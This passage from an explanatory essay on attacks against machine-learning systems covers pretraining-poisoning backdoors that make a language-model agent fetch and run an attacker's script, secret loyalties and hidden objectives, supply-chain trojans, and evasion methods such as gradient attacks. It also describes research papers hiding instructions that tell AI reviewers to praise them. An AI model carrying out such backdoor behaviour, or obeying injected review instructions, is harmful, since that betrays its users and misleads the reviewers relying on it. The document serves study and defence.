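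The result held for other behaviours and another stage of training. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples also determined how reliably a trigger switched the output from English to German. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

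Gibberish is useless to a thief or a spy, so the main experiment is a case of sabotage. A saboteur would still need the trigger to appear when people use the model. They could, for instance, choose a phrase that people already type, such as the name of a product or a political movement, so that the model fails whenever somebody asks about it.

The experiments don't show whether such a backdoor survives the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The behaviours tested were also simple, and the largest model was small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

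### Tests of a harder backdoor

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a backdoor could survive later training and produce a more complex behaviour. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

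The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would occur naturally on some computers. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command after all the training.

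| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable, since a rate of 92.7% is compatible with an average success rate of only about 8% per attempt. But an agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs it to run the script only once.

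The poisoned documents worked best when they stated the link between the command and the file path as fact. When they instead imitated conversations in which an assistant typed the command, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate with the file-path trigger was 3.2%. The 92.7% rate came from documents such as invented technical notes, which said that the command belonged with such a path. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites an imitated reply more easily than a learned belief. Documents that state the link as fact are also harder to filter, because they read like ordinary technical prose.

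This result answers the question about survival, at least for small models, but it doesn't extend the 250-document finding to harder behaviours. Hu and colleagues also tried a much smaller dose of 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger. This was about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues had used. The 4-billion-parameter agent then ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. That figure comes from a single training run, and a dose 20 times as large produced a rate of 0.8%. Both rates are well below the 20% reached in the same setting with the full 0.1% dose.

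An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of doing this through website comments. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 180,000 crawled pages, then simulated the attack on saved copies of pages. Text-extraction software kept the inserted comment in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use to select training data. Multiplying the three percentages gives a chance of about 0.13%.

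At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which roughly 6,500 would have a comment section. Automated posting could do this, but the comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 250-document experiment. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed almost all gibberish poison, the kind used in the best-known result, but about two-thirds of false claims survived.

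Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. This shifted the models' preferences, but clean instruction training removed more of the effect from larger models. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters and under 15% at 709 million. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. The two studies used different poison and measured different things, so neither refutes the other, but together they show that larger models are not always easier to poison.

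### Sabotage, subversion and tampering

A backdoor like Hu and colleagues' could serve any aim, since the script might copy the user's files, delete them or send a payment. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting advanced models, divides such cases differently. Model sabotage degrades the model, for example by making it less intelligent or causing it to waste computation. Model subversion embeds behaviour that makes the model advance the attacker's interests.

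Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms of subversion. A systematic political bias is the least worrying, because evaluators can find it by asking many political questions. A basic backdoor stays hidden until a trigger appears. The most serious form is a secret loyalty, where a model works for the attacker in many situations without a trigger and conceals this. They think current models lack the abilities this would require but may acquire them soon.

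Their definition of "sabotage" is narrower than one based on the attacker's aim. They class the gibberish backdoor as subversion because it depends on a trigger, although its only use is to make the model fail. They also class as subversion their example of a military drone that refuses to attack targets with a certain marking, although its owner has suffered sabotage in the ordinary sense. They classify changes by how they work and how hard they are to find. Routine tests reveal general degradation but may miss a hidden trigger. This distinction is useful for planning defences but does little to identify what the attacker wants.

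Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and largely dismiss criminals, who could earn more from ransomware or data theft. That may be right for the most advanced language models, but it is less convincing for the bank, where a criminal with an ordinary account could shift the threshold with 16 strange payments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a third term, tampering, for interference with a system's development that alters its behaviour in use. Its examples are backdoors and hidden objectives. It describes tampering as unproven in practice, although researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some researchers expect attackers to be able to insert objectives that are hard to detect, while others expect security measures to be sufficient.

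That assessment dates from February 2026. Hu and colleagues' experiment in October makes tampering through public data more plausible, but it used small models and inserted the poison directly into the training set. Banerjee and Aarne claim a real case from 2025, in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and the model DeepSeek R1 learned from it in a way that let users bypass its safeguards. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote, so the case is suggestive but not independently confirmed.

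### Entry through the supply chain

An attacker may be able to sabotage a model through its supply chain, without approaching its owner. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes data sources, labelling services, preprocessing code and model parameters in that supply chain. Many companies download a general model and retrain it for their own task. Polyakov gives the example of a firm that adapts a public image-recognition model to detect cancer. If an attacker has replaced the public model with a trojaned copy, the firm starts from that copy, however careful its own training is.

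Attackers already use this route to deliver ordinary malware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* reports that investigators found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and such models were still turning up a year later. The files exploited the Pickle format, which can run code as soon as somebody opens the file. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton, which had the same name as a component of the AI library PyTorch. The standard installation tool installed the fake instead of the real component, and the fake sent user names, network addresses and private files to the attackers.

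These cases show that developers will install tampered files from trusted sites. The harmful part was code that attacked the developer's computer, and the survey reports no change in the models' answers, so the cases are not evidence that trojaned models are in circulation.

A trojan can also stay inactive until the buyer prepares the model for use. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The survey cites experiments in which this compression triggered the trojan. A company that tested the model only before compressing it would miss the harmful behaviour.

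### How well the defences work

A developer can protect a finished model with a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file does. The developer signs the hash, and users check it before they run the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defence against an attacker who swaps a good model for a poisoned one. It is less useful during training, because the parameters change constantly and there is no fixed value to compare them with. A signature also doesn't show that the training data were clean. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text and signs the resulting model, the model will pass every later check.

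Crude edits to the parameters are easier to catch. Setting many of them to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise causes a sudden rise in loss over that of the copies developers save during training.

Data provenance means recording where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. It helps an investigator trace a problem and lets a developer exclude untrusted sources. But a record can show that a comment came from a real news site without showing who wrote it or why. Banerjee and Aarne recommend provenance records but don't measure how many attacks they would stop.

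The filters in Graf and colleagues' test removed 94.5% of pages with planted comments but also 92.8% of pages with natural comments, so they were mostly rejecting low-quality pages rather than recognising poison. Even a very accurate poison filter might not be enough. If it caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker could plant 250,000 documents so that 250 got through. By Banerjee and Aarne's estimate, those 250,000 documents would make up only about 0.0003% of the text used to train a very large model. The filter would also have to avoid flagging honest text, since a false-positive rate of 1% would discard a trillion tokens from a collection of 100 trillion.

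Some poisoned data is very hard to detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language-model judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of how the attack worked. In another attack, the training data contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, and the model learned both by generalising from other examples.

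After training, an owner can search the model for triggers, but trying inputs one by one is hopeless if the trigger is a random string. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion strings of just three tokens. Ordinary tests don't help either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean one, and almost never produced the malicious command without the trigger. Examining a model's internal values is more promising. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which simple probes detected deliberately planted backdoors, but they warn that attackers could design backdoors to evade such methods.

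Retraining on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, as it did in the language-switching experiment, but an owner can't rely on it. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

They therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command to download and run a script. The owner can block such commands, require a person's approval or confine the agent to an isolated machine. They didn't measure how well this works. Checking actions would do little against an agent that plants subtle errors in the code it writes, since writing code is what its owner asked it to do.

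## Fraud: causing a wrong decision for gain

An attack is fraud, in the technical sense, if the attacker wants a learning system to produce a wrong output and wants to benefit from that output. Because both conditions concern the attacker's aim, a thief whose disguised payment is blocked has still attempted fraud.

An output is wrong if the system's owner, knowing all the facts, would have decided differently. A borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score has changed the facts, so the higher score is correct. If the borrower instead moves the debts into a relative's name for a week, the score is wrong because the bank would reject it if it knew.

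Fraud can take place at any stage. The O'Reilly article *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* describes a hypothetical insider who adds a rule to a company's scoring code. The rule gives a favourable decision to anyone who claims to be 0 years old and to have lived at the same address for 99 years. The insider, or a friend, then applies with those values. More often, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises the input. This is called evasion, and CSET considers it the most common type of attack on machine learning.

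### Fraud in law

Fraud in law traditionally requires deceiving a person or an organisation. A model holds no beliefs, so legislators have had to extend the concept to cover machines. Germany has a separate offence of computer fraud, which involves manipulating the result of data processing instead of deceiving a person. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations submitted to a system or device, with or without human involvement.

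The English offence still differs from the technical category, because it requires dishonesty and the gain must be money or other property. A researcher who tricks an automated reviewer into praising a paper gains a publication, which may not count. The Act also covers people who only want to cause somebody else a loss. A rival who feeds false information to the bank's model purely to cost the bank money could therefore be committing fraud in law, although a classification by aim would treat the attack as sabotage.

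### A prank, a disguise and a flood of false alarms

Suppose a student puts a sticker on a college building for fun, so that a photo app labels the building a dinosaur. The condition that the attacker benefits would exclude almost nothing if enjoyment counted, because every attacker wants something. The benefit should therefore come from what the output leads to, such as a payment going through or a door opening. The prank isn't fraud, and it is sabotage only if the student wants to make the app unreliable.

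A citizen who hides from face recognition is a more awkward case. O'Reilly's *You created a machine learning application now make sure its secure* mentions CV Dazzle, which uses make-up and hairstyles as camouflage. Someone who wears it past a police camera meets both conditions, because they want the system to miss their face and they benefit when the police have no record of them. O'Reilly's *Chapter 5. Security for Machine Learning* describes another case that meets both, in which Islamic State operatives blurred their logos to get propaganda past social media filters.

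Few people would judge these two cases alike, but "fraud", like "espionage", implies no blame here.

In the third case, an attacker causes so many false alarms that the bank's staff switch the screening off, and then steals freely. Causing the alarms is sabotage, even though the attacker ends up richer, because almost any set of false alarms would have worked. The later thefts are ordinary theft, because the model is no longer running. A false alarm can be fraud if the attacker profits from that particular alarm. For example, a bidder might make a rival's deposit look suspicious so that the bank blocks it on the last day of an auction.

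### Five grades of aim

Attackers also differ in how specific an error they need, and Polyakov's Towards Data Science article lists five grades of specificity. The examples below apply them to a door that opens for faces it recognises.

| Grade | Example at the door |
|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | The system still names the right person, but with much less confidence |
| Misclassification | The system takes an intruder for anyone else |
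| Targeted misclassification | Some image, perhaps a meaningless pattern, passes for the director |
| Source/target misclassification | One particular intruder passes for the director |
| Universal misclassification | A pair of patterned glasses makes any wearer pass for the director |

Fraud may require only the easiest grade of attack, reducing the model's confidence. If a bank's staff review every payment that the model considers at least 90% likely to be criminal, a thief just has to lower that figure to 89%. When a model has two possible answers, such as "pass" and "block", misclassification and targeted misclassification are the same task because there is only one wrong answer. Causing a specific error is much harder than causing any error when there are thousands of possible answers, as in face recognition.

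### The smallest change that works

Researchers usually treat evasion as a search for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. In the bank's case, the thief has a payment x that the model blocks and looks for a change δ:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ; θ) < t

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and t is the blocking threshold. Suppose a simple model has two features, a and b, and flags any input whose score, 3a + 4b − 10, is above 0. The input (2, 2) scores 6 + 8 − 10 = 4, so the model flags it.

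The boundary between flagged and unflagged inputs is a straight line, and the shortest path from an input to the boundary meets it at a right angle. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the distance for any linear model as |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where w holds the weights and b is the constant. In the example, ‖w‖ is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the distance is 4/5 = 0.8. An attacker who can't change both features freely has to move the input further.

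| What the attacker can change | Nearest input that works | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | (1.52, 1.36) | 0.80 |
| Only b | (2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Only a | (0.67, 2) | 1.33 |
| Only a, in whole steps | (0, 2) | 2.00 |
| Only a, and only upwards | none | impossible |

The first three inputs lie exactly on the boundary, give or take rounding, so the attacker would go very slightly further.

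Photographs place few such limits on an attacker. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and an attacker with the file can change all of them. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in a linear model. If the attacker shifts every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the score changes by about 5.9. That would more than cancel a score of 4, and nobody would see the difference. The same shift in both features of the small model would change its score by only 0.03. This is one reason, as CSET notes, models with few inputs are often harder to evade.

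Malware is harder to disguise than a photograph. Polyakov points out that the attacker can change fewer features, and each change must help fool the detector without breaking the program. Payment fraud has similar limits. A thief can choose when to make a purchase and split it into smaller ones, but can't alter the cardholder's past spending, and the money has to reach an account the thief controls.

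These limits make evasion harder but not impossible, because a program can contain material that never runs. In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber got malware past Cylance's machine-learning detector by adding text taken from a video game to each file. The text made the files look more like harmless software to the detector and left their malicious parts unchanged.

Fraudsters can sometimes make large changes, which the formula doesn't show. A change to a photograph must be small so that people don't notice it. But if nobody looks at a payment before it goes through, the thief can change it as much as they like, provided it still delivers the money. The thief cares about the fees or delay the change causes, and these may have little to do with ‖δ‖.

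### Following the gradient

For a neural network, the boundary is curved and no simple formula gives the distance to it. An attacker with white-box access can instead follow the gradient of the loss, much as in model inversion. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the standard method, projected gradient descent. The attacker repeats this step:

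x′ ← proj(x′ + α · sign(∇ ℓ(f(x′; θ), y)))

Here y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss, and sign keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient. The step therefore moves every pixel by the same amount α, in whichever direction makes the correct answer less likely. The function proj then keeps each pixel within a fixed distance ε of its original value. On small photographs, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to white. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer and moves in the opposite direction.

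CSET used this method on a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. An image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes that were hard to see, it labelled the picture a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack program had fewer than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second.

Other methods change fewer pixels by larger amounts. Polyakov describes one in which the attacker calculates how strongly each pixel influences each possible answer, changes the most influential pixel, and moves on to the next if the answer stays the same.

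### Attacking a substitute

A thief with an ordinary bank account can't calculate the gradient, because that requires θ. One alternative is to start with an input that already gets the desired answer and gradually change it towards the input they want to submit, keeping only changes that don't affect the answer. This method needs only the model's answers, but to get them from the bank, the thief would have to make a long series of test payments.

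The attacker can also train a substitute model, perhaps by model extraction, and use it to work out the attack. This succeeds surprisingly often because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries. In the two-feature example, suppose the substitute has the two weights swapped, giving a score of 4a + 3b − 10. The shortest change that gets the input past the substitute is again 0.8, but in a slightly different direction. It takes the input to (1.36, 1.52), where the real model's score is 0.16, so the attack just fails. Extending the change to 0.84 in the same direction gets the input past the real model, and this is only about 5% larger than the change needed with the correct weights.

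Real models differ in more complicated ways, so attackers have no guarantee of success. An attack meant to cause a specific error is less likely to transfer to another model than one meant to cause any error. CSET expects that its doctored photograph would fool many other classifiers, but that few would label it a triceratops. This protects a door with face recognition more than a bank's fraud detector, because an intruder has to be mistaken for someone on the list, while a thief only needs the payment not to be classified as fraud.

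### From road signs to automated reviewers

The best-known physical demonstrations involve cars. In 2017, researchers made road signs unreadable to a recognition system by adding marks that looked like graffiti or art. According to Polyakov, this worked in 84% of cases on video taken from different angles. CSET reports that in 2019 the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla swerve by placing a small sticker on the road.

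These experiments showed that an attacker doesn't need access to the image file. But they are poor examples of fraud, because it is hard to see how anybody would profit from a car misreading a sign. Someone who did this to hurt the passengers would be using the model's error as a weapon. It would be fraud if, say, the owner of a toll road altered a sign so that self-driving cars took the toll road instead of a free one.

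Language models that assess documents offer a clearer opportunity for gain. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found research papers containing hidden instructions that told AI tools to give a positive review. The text was white or tiny, so a human reader would miss it. This is prompt injection used for fraud, since the author wants a favourable judgement that the paper may not deserve. The discovery does not show that any paper got a better review as a result.

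An attacker who hides text in a paper or a CV doesn't need the model's gradients or have to keep the change small. The document can hold any amount of invisible text without losing its value to the author, so the limits that protect a malware detector hardly apply. The model's owner can block hidden text by giving the model only what a person would see on the page, but visible wording could still influence the model's decision more than it should.

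The bank could create the same weakness if it let a language model review suspicious payments. Payers can usually add a short reference to a transfer, and a thief might use it to claim that the bank's compliance team had already approved the payment. A language model would read that text, which the logistic regression does not use.

### Training on attacked inputs

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Bartoldson and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another:

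choose θ to minimise the average of max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), with the maximum over all δ in which no pixel changes by more than ε

The inner problem is to find the attacker's most damaging change to each input, and the outer problem is to train the model as usual on the changed inputs. Developers usually approximate the solution to the inner problem with ten gradient steps, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

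Researchers report such a model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public ranking, measures robust accuracy with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each collection of photographs and, in the last column, the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model.

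| Photographs | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so unlisted models may do better. The comparison with the best ordinary model also overstates the accuracy lost to the defence, because the two models often have different architectures. When Bunzel compared only models with the same architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. At the bank, a loss of that size would block many more honest customers' payments every day, even without an attack.

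Robust accuracy is also an average over test images, whereas a fraudster can choose which input to submit. On CIFAR-10, the attacks made the model misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise got right. An impostor who tried ten photographs on an equally robust face-recognition system would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once if the results were independent. Photographs of the same face probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the figure. Limiting attempts would help the system's owner more than raising robust accuracy by a few percentage points.

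Larger models and more data improve robust accuracy slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million artificial images to reach 74% on CIFAR-10, about three points above the previous record. They estimated that matching human performance through scale alone would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, no matter how much computing power was used for training.

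The test itself partly explains this ceiling. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some no longer matched their labels. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to human viewers. Such an image doesn't meet the first condition for fraud, because the model's answer is no longer clearly wrong.

### A radius with a guarantee

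Another weakness of adversarial training is that a model may resist every known attack but fail against a new one. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences of this general kind. They developed the mathematics of an alternative, randomised smoothing, which gives each input a certified radius. No change smaller than this radius can alter the model's answer.

The owner adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning answer has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B, the certified radius is

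R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. With two possible answers, the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

In the proof, the worst model consistent with the observed p_A is a linear model whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the input by ‖δ‖, this model's probability of giving the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The answer stays the same while that probability is above one half, which is true for every change smaller than R. Any other model with the same p_A is at least as hard to fool.

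In the two-feature example, noise with σ = 0.5 shifts the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The score starts at 4, which is 1.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model flags about 94.5% of the noisy copies. The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. The bank doesn't need smoothing for its logistic regression, because it can calculate that distance directly, but smoothing is useful for neural networks, where nobody can do this calculation.

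Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee out to a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Later models do better, but the owner still has to choose between accuracy and a large radius, because more noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tried to reduce this trade-off by using a second model to choose the noise level for each image. Their ImageNet results show certified accuracy, in per cent, at five radii.

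| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every image | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 for every image | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Choosing the noise for each image avoids the worst results in the other two rows, though it is not the best at any radius. The zero in the first row comes from the limited number of samples. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the owner can only be confident that p_A is at least about 0.9993, which limits the radius to 1.6.

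These radii are small compared with the attacks in RobustBench. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 8 steps out of 255 to 1,000 pixels. The ImageNet test allows an attacker to change all 150,528 numbers in an image by 4 steps each, which gives a total change of size 6.1. The guarantee is also slow to compute. On one high-end graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per small CIFAR-10 image for the standard method and 23 seconds for their own.

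Distance between payments is hard to define. A certified radius treats a change in the amount and a change in the merchant's country as movements in the same space, so its meaning depends on how the bank converts them into numbers. A thief might cover a large distance with little effort by using a different shop. Similarly, CSET notes that an image defence designed for one measure of change, such as the average change per pixel, may fail against an attacker who limits the maximum change instead.

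### Do laboratory attacks overstate the danger?

Sceptics can argue that the standard experiments give the attacker unrealistic advantages. The attacker has white-box access, edits the image file directly and needs only one component to fail. Polyakov points out that tiny changes spread over a whole image often disappear when a camera photographs the real object, so physical attacks need larger changes in fewer places. A car that misreads a stop sign may still stop because its laser detects crossing traffic, and a bank may phone the customer before it releases a large payment.

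In a survey by Mirsky and colleagues, academics worried most about attackers fooling biometric checks such as face recognition, while people in industry worried most about attackers using AI to reverse-engineer software and steal its secrets.

Defenders of the laboratory tests reply that the worst case is still worth measuring, because an owner can't count on the attacker knowing less. Attackers can use substitute models to make up for much of the missing knowledge, and Mirsky and colleagues point out that they can download ready-made tools. An impostor who can feed a file straight into an identity-checking app bypasses the camera. The standard test also doesn't always favour the attacker, because it forbids large changes. The people who blurred logos or hid instructions in research papers had no reason to keep within its limit of 8/255.

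The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Robust accuracy measures how well a model's answers hold up against small changes to its input, and the results leave little doubt that image classifiers remain fragile. It doesn't measure how often fraud succeeds, because that also depends on what the attacker can change, how many attempts they get, and what other checks apply before money is paid. For example, a payment model that resists every small change may still miss fraud that relies on a large one. A photograph classifier with 75% robust accuracy may be safe in a system that checks its answers.

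This is why CSET puts more faith in the design of the whole system than in making the model robust. It expects attackers to keep the advantage, since finding a new attack takes fewer resources than retraining a model. Regular updates force attackers to keep adapting, but also give them a way to poison the training data. A useful test for the bank would be to give testers ordinary accounts, let them change only what a thief could change, and measure how much money they get out.

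## How the categories map onto confidentiality, integrity and availability

The three aims have obvious counterparts among the three security properties, but the match does not always hold. Espionage exposes a secret, which is a loss of confidentiality. Fraud makes the system reach a decision that its owner would not have authorised, which is a loss of integrity. Sabotage stops people from using the service, which is a loss of availability. Because there are exceptions, the two schemes are not just different names for the same categories, and knowing what an attacker wanted is not always enough to know what the owner stood to lose.

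### The premise that fails

The argument for the mapping needs three premises:

1. Each step of an attack has one direct aim.
2. Each aim has a matching property. A spy needs a secret to get out, a fraudster needs a wrong decision, and a saboteur needs the service to fail.
3. The attacker reaches each aim by violating the matching property and no other.

Classifying each step of a campaign separately makes it workable to assign a single aim, although cases such as the raised blocking threshold remain hard. The pairing of aims with security properties describes the typical attack of each kind well enough, but it does not hold in general, because attackers often violate more than the matching property and sometimes a different one altogether.

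A successful attack can violate more than one property, so it is too simple to match espionage only with confidentiality, fraud only with integrity and sabotage only with availability. Successful espionage always violates confidentiality because the spy learns a secret, but it also violates integrity if the spy tampered with the training data to get that secret. Successful fraud always violates integrity, at least for the system as a whole, because it causes a wrong decision, but it may also violate availability.

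Sabotage does not always violate the same property. A saboteur can stop a system or make its answers worthless, but can also run up the owner's bill with sponge inputs, which are designed to make a model use more energy or computation. If the service stays fast and its answers stay correct, this attack arguably violates none of the three properties, unless a service has to be affordable to count as available.

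### Nine combinations of aim and property

Each cell below gives an example of an attacker pursuing the aim on the left by causing the loss at the top. "Weak" marks examples where the loss only prepares for a later step or does harm only if other people act on it.

| Aim | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Copying a model from its answers | Adding training data to learn how a system decides, or to make it leak more | Weak: overloading the monitor that looks for suspicious queries, then extracting the model |
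| Sabotage | Weak: publishing a spam filter's parameters so that every spammer can evade it | Poisoning a spam filter until it blocks honest mail | Sending a service sponge inputs until it slows to a halt |
| Fraud | Weak: reading the blocking threshold in a stolen file, then keeping a payment just below it | Disguising a criminal payment so that the model passes it | Overloading a detector that lets payments through when it fails |

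Searching for nappies to test how a social network identifies pregnant users is espionage through a loss of integrity, because the searches feed the system false data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) cites research in which poisoning also made membership inference easier. Their explanation is that poisoning can increase overfitting, where a model matches its training records too closely.

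A spy could also damage a model's integrity to get at its secrets. In the membership test, models predicted the weekly supermarket payment about equally well with or without the record, so the likelihood ratio Λ was about 0.9. Suppose the spy adds copies of the payment with the wrong label before the bank trains its model. Training on these copies shifts a model's predictions towards the wrong label, but less so if the model also trained on the genuine record. If the mean of φ falls to 0.5 without the record and 2.5 with it, and the bank's model gives 2.5, then Λ rises to e², or about 7.4. These φ values are invented for illustration.

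Sabotage through a loss of integrity has a long history in spam filtering. In a 2008 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the training data included spam containing long runs of words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more legitimate messages. It still classified every message promptly, so all the damage came from wrong classifications.

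Whether an attacker can commit fraud by making a model unavailable depends on what the system does when the model fails. If the bank approves any payment that its fraud-detection model fails to score in time, a thief can get a payment through by overloading the server instead of fooling the model. The model loses availability, and the bank's payment system loses integrity because it approves a payment that it should have blocked.

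This is fraud only if the automatic approval counts as a decision by the learning system. It is reasonable to count it as one, because the bank chose in advance what answer to give when there is no score. The case is different when false alarms lead the staff to switch the screening off, because the learning system then makes no decisions.

The weaker matches between attack categories and security properties add less. Stealing a decision threshold is a separate act of espionage, and the fraud that follows still ends in a wrong decision. A spam filter with public parameters works as before until spammers exploit them. Overloading a monitor only enables an extraction, which breaches confidentiality as usual.

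An attacker's aim only partly predicts which property an attack will compromise. Espionage is likely to cause a loss of confidentiality, and fraud is likely to cause a wrong decision somewhere in the system, but sabotage has no similarly predictable effect. Inferring the aim from the compromised property is even less reliable, because a loss of integrity can serve all three aims.

### One poisoned model, five classifications

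Researchers who apply the three properties to learning systems disagree about how to classify poisoning that ruins accuracy. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, 2019) lists a medical example in which researchers added malicious records to data for predicting doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the predicted dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

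Siva Kumar and colleagues classify all poisoning as an attack on integrity, although they compare indiscriminate poisoning to denial of service. Vassilev and colleagues classify indiscriminate poisoning as an attack on availability. Their examples include attacks that maximise the average error of a linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number. The warfarin attack seems to be one of these.

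Siva Kumar and colleagues define availability differently from Vassilev and colleagues. For Siva Kumar and colleagues, a system is available if authorised people can access it, and doctors can still access a poisoned model that recommends the wrong dose. Vassilev and colleagues require access to be timely and reliable, and although the poisoned model still answers on time, nobody could safely rely on it.

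In *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, an early survey, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explain why attacks on integrity are hard to separate from attacks on availability. They consider availability ill defined for a model in isolation. A model is a function f(x; θ) that returns an output for every input, so only the system around it can go offline. In their scheme, an attack on integrity produces outputs of the attacker's choosing, while an attack on availability prevents access to meaningful outputs. They add that attackers often use the same methods for both.

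| Taxonomy | Property violated by poisoning that ruins accuracy |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Integrity or availability, depending on what the attacker wants |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Integrity |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Availability |
| Kiribuchi and colleagues | Integrity, as a malfunction of the model |
| Wang and Luan | Integrity |

A result by Kearns and others, cited by Papernot and colleagues, shows that lost integrity turns into lost availability gradually. If an attacker can alter a share β of a large training set, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below β / (1 − β). This minimum is about 5.3% with 5% of the data altered, 25% with 20% altered, and 50% with a third altered, which for a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. A model with 5% errors still works and one with 50% errors is useless, but the formula has no threshold at which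 lost integrity becomes lost availability.

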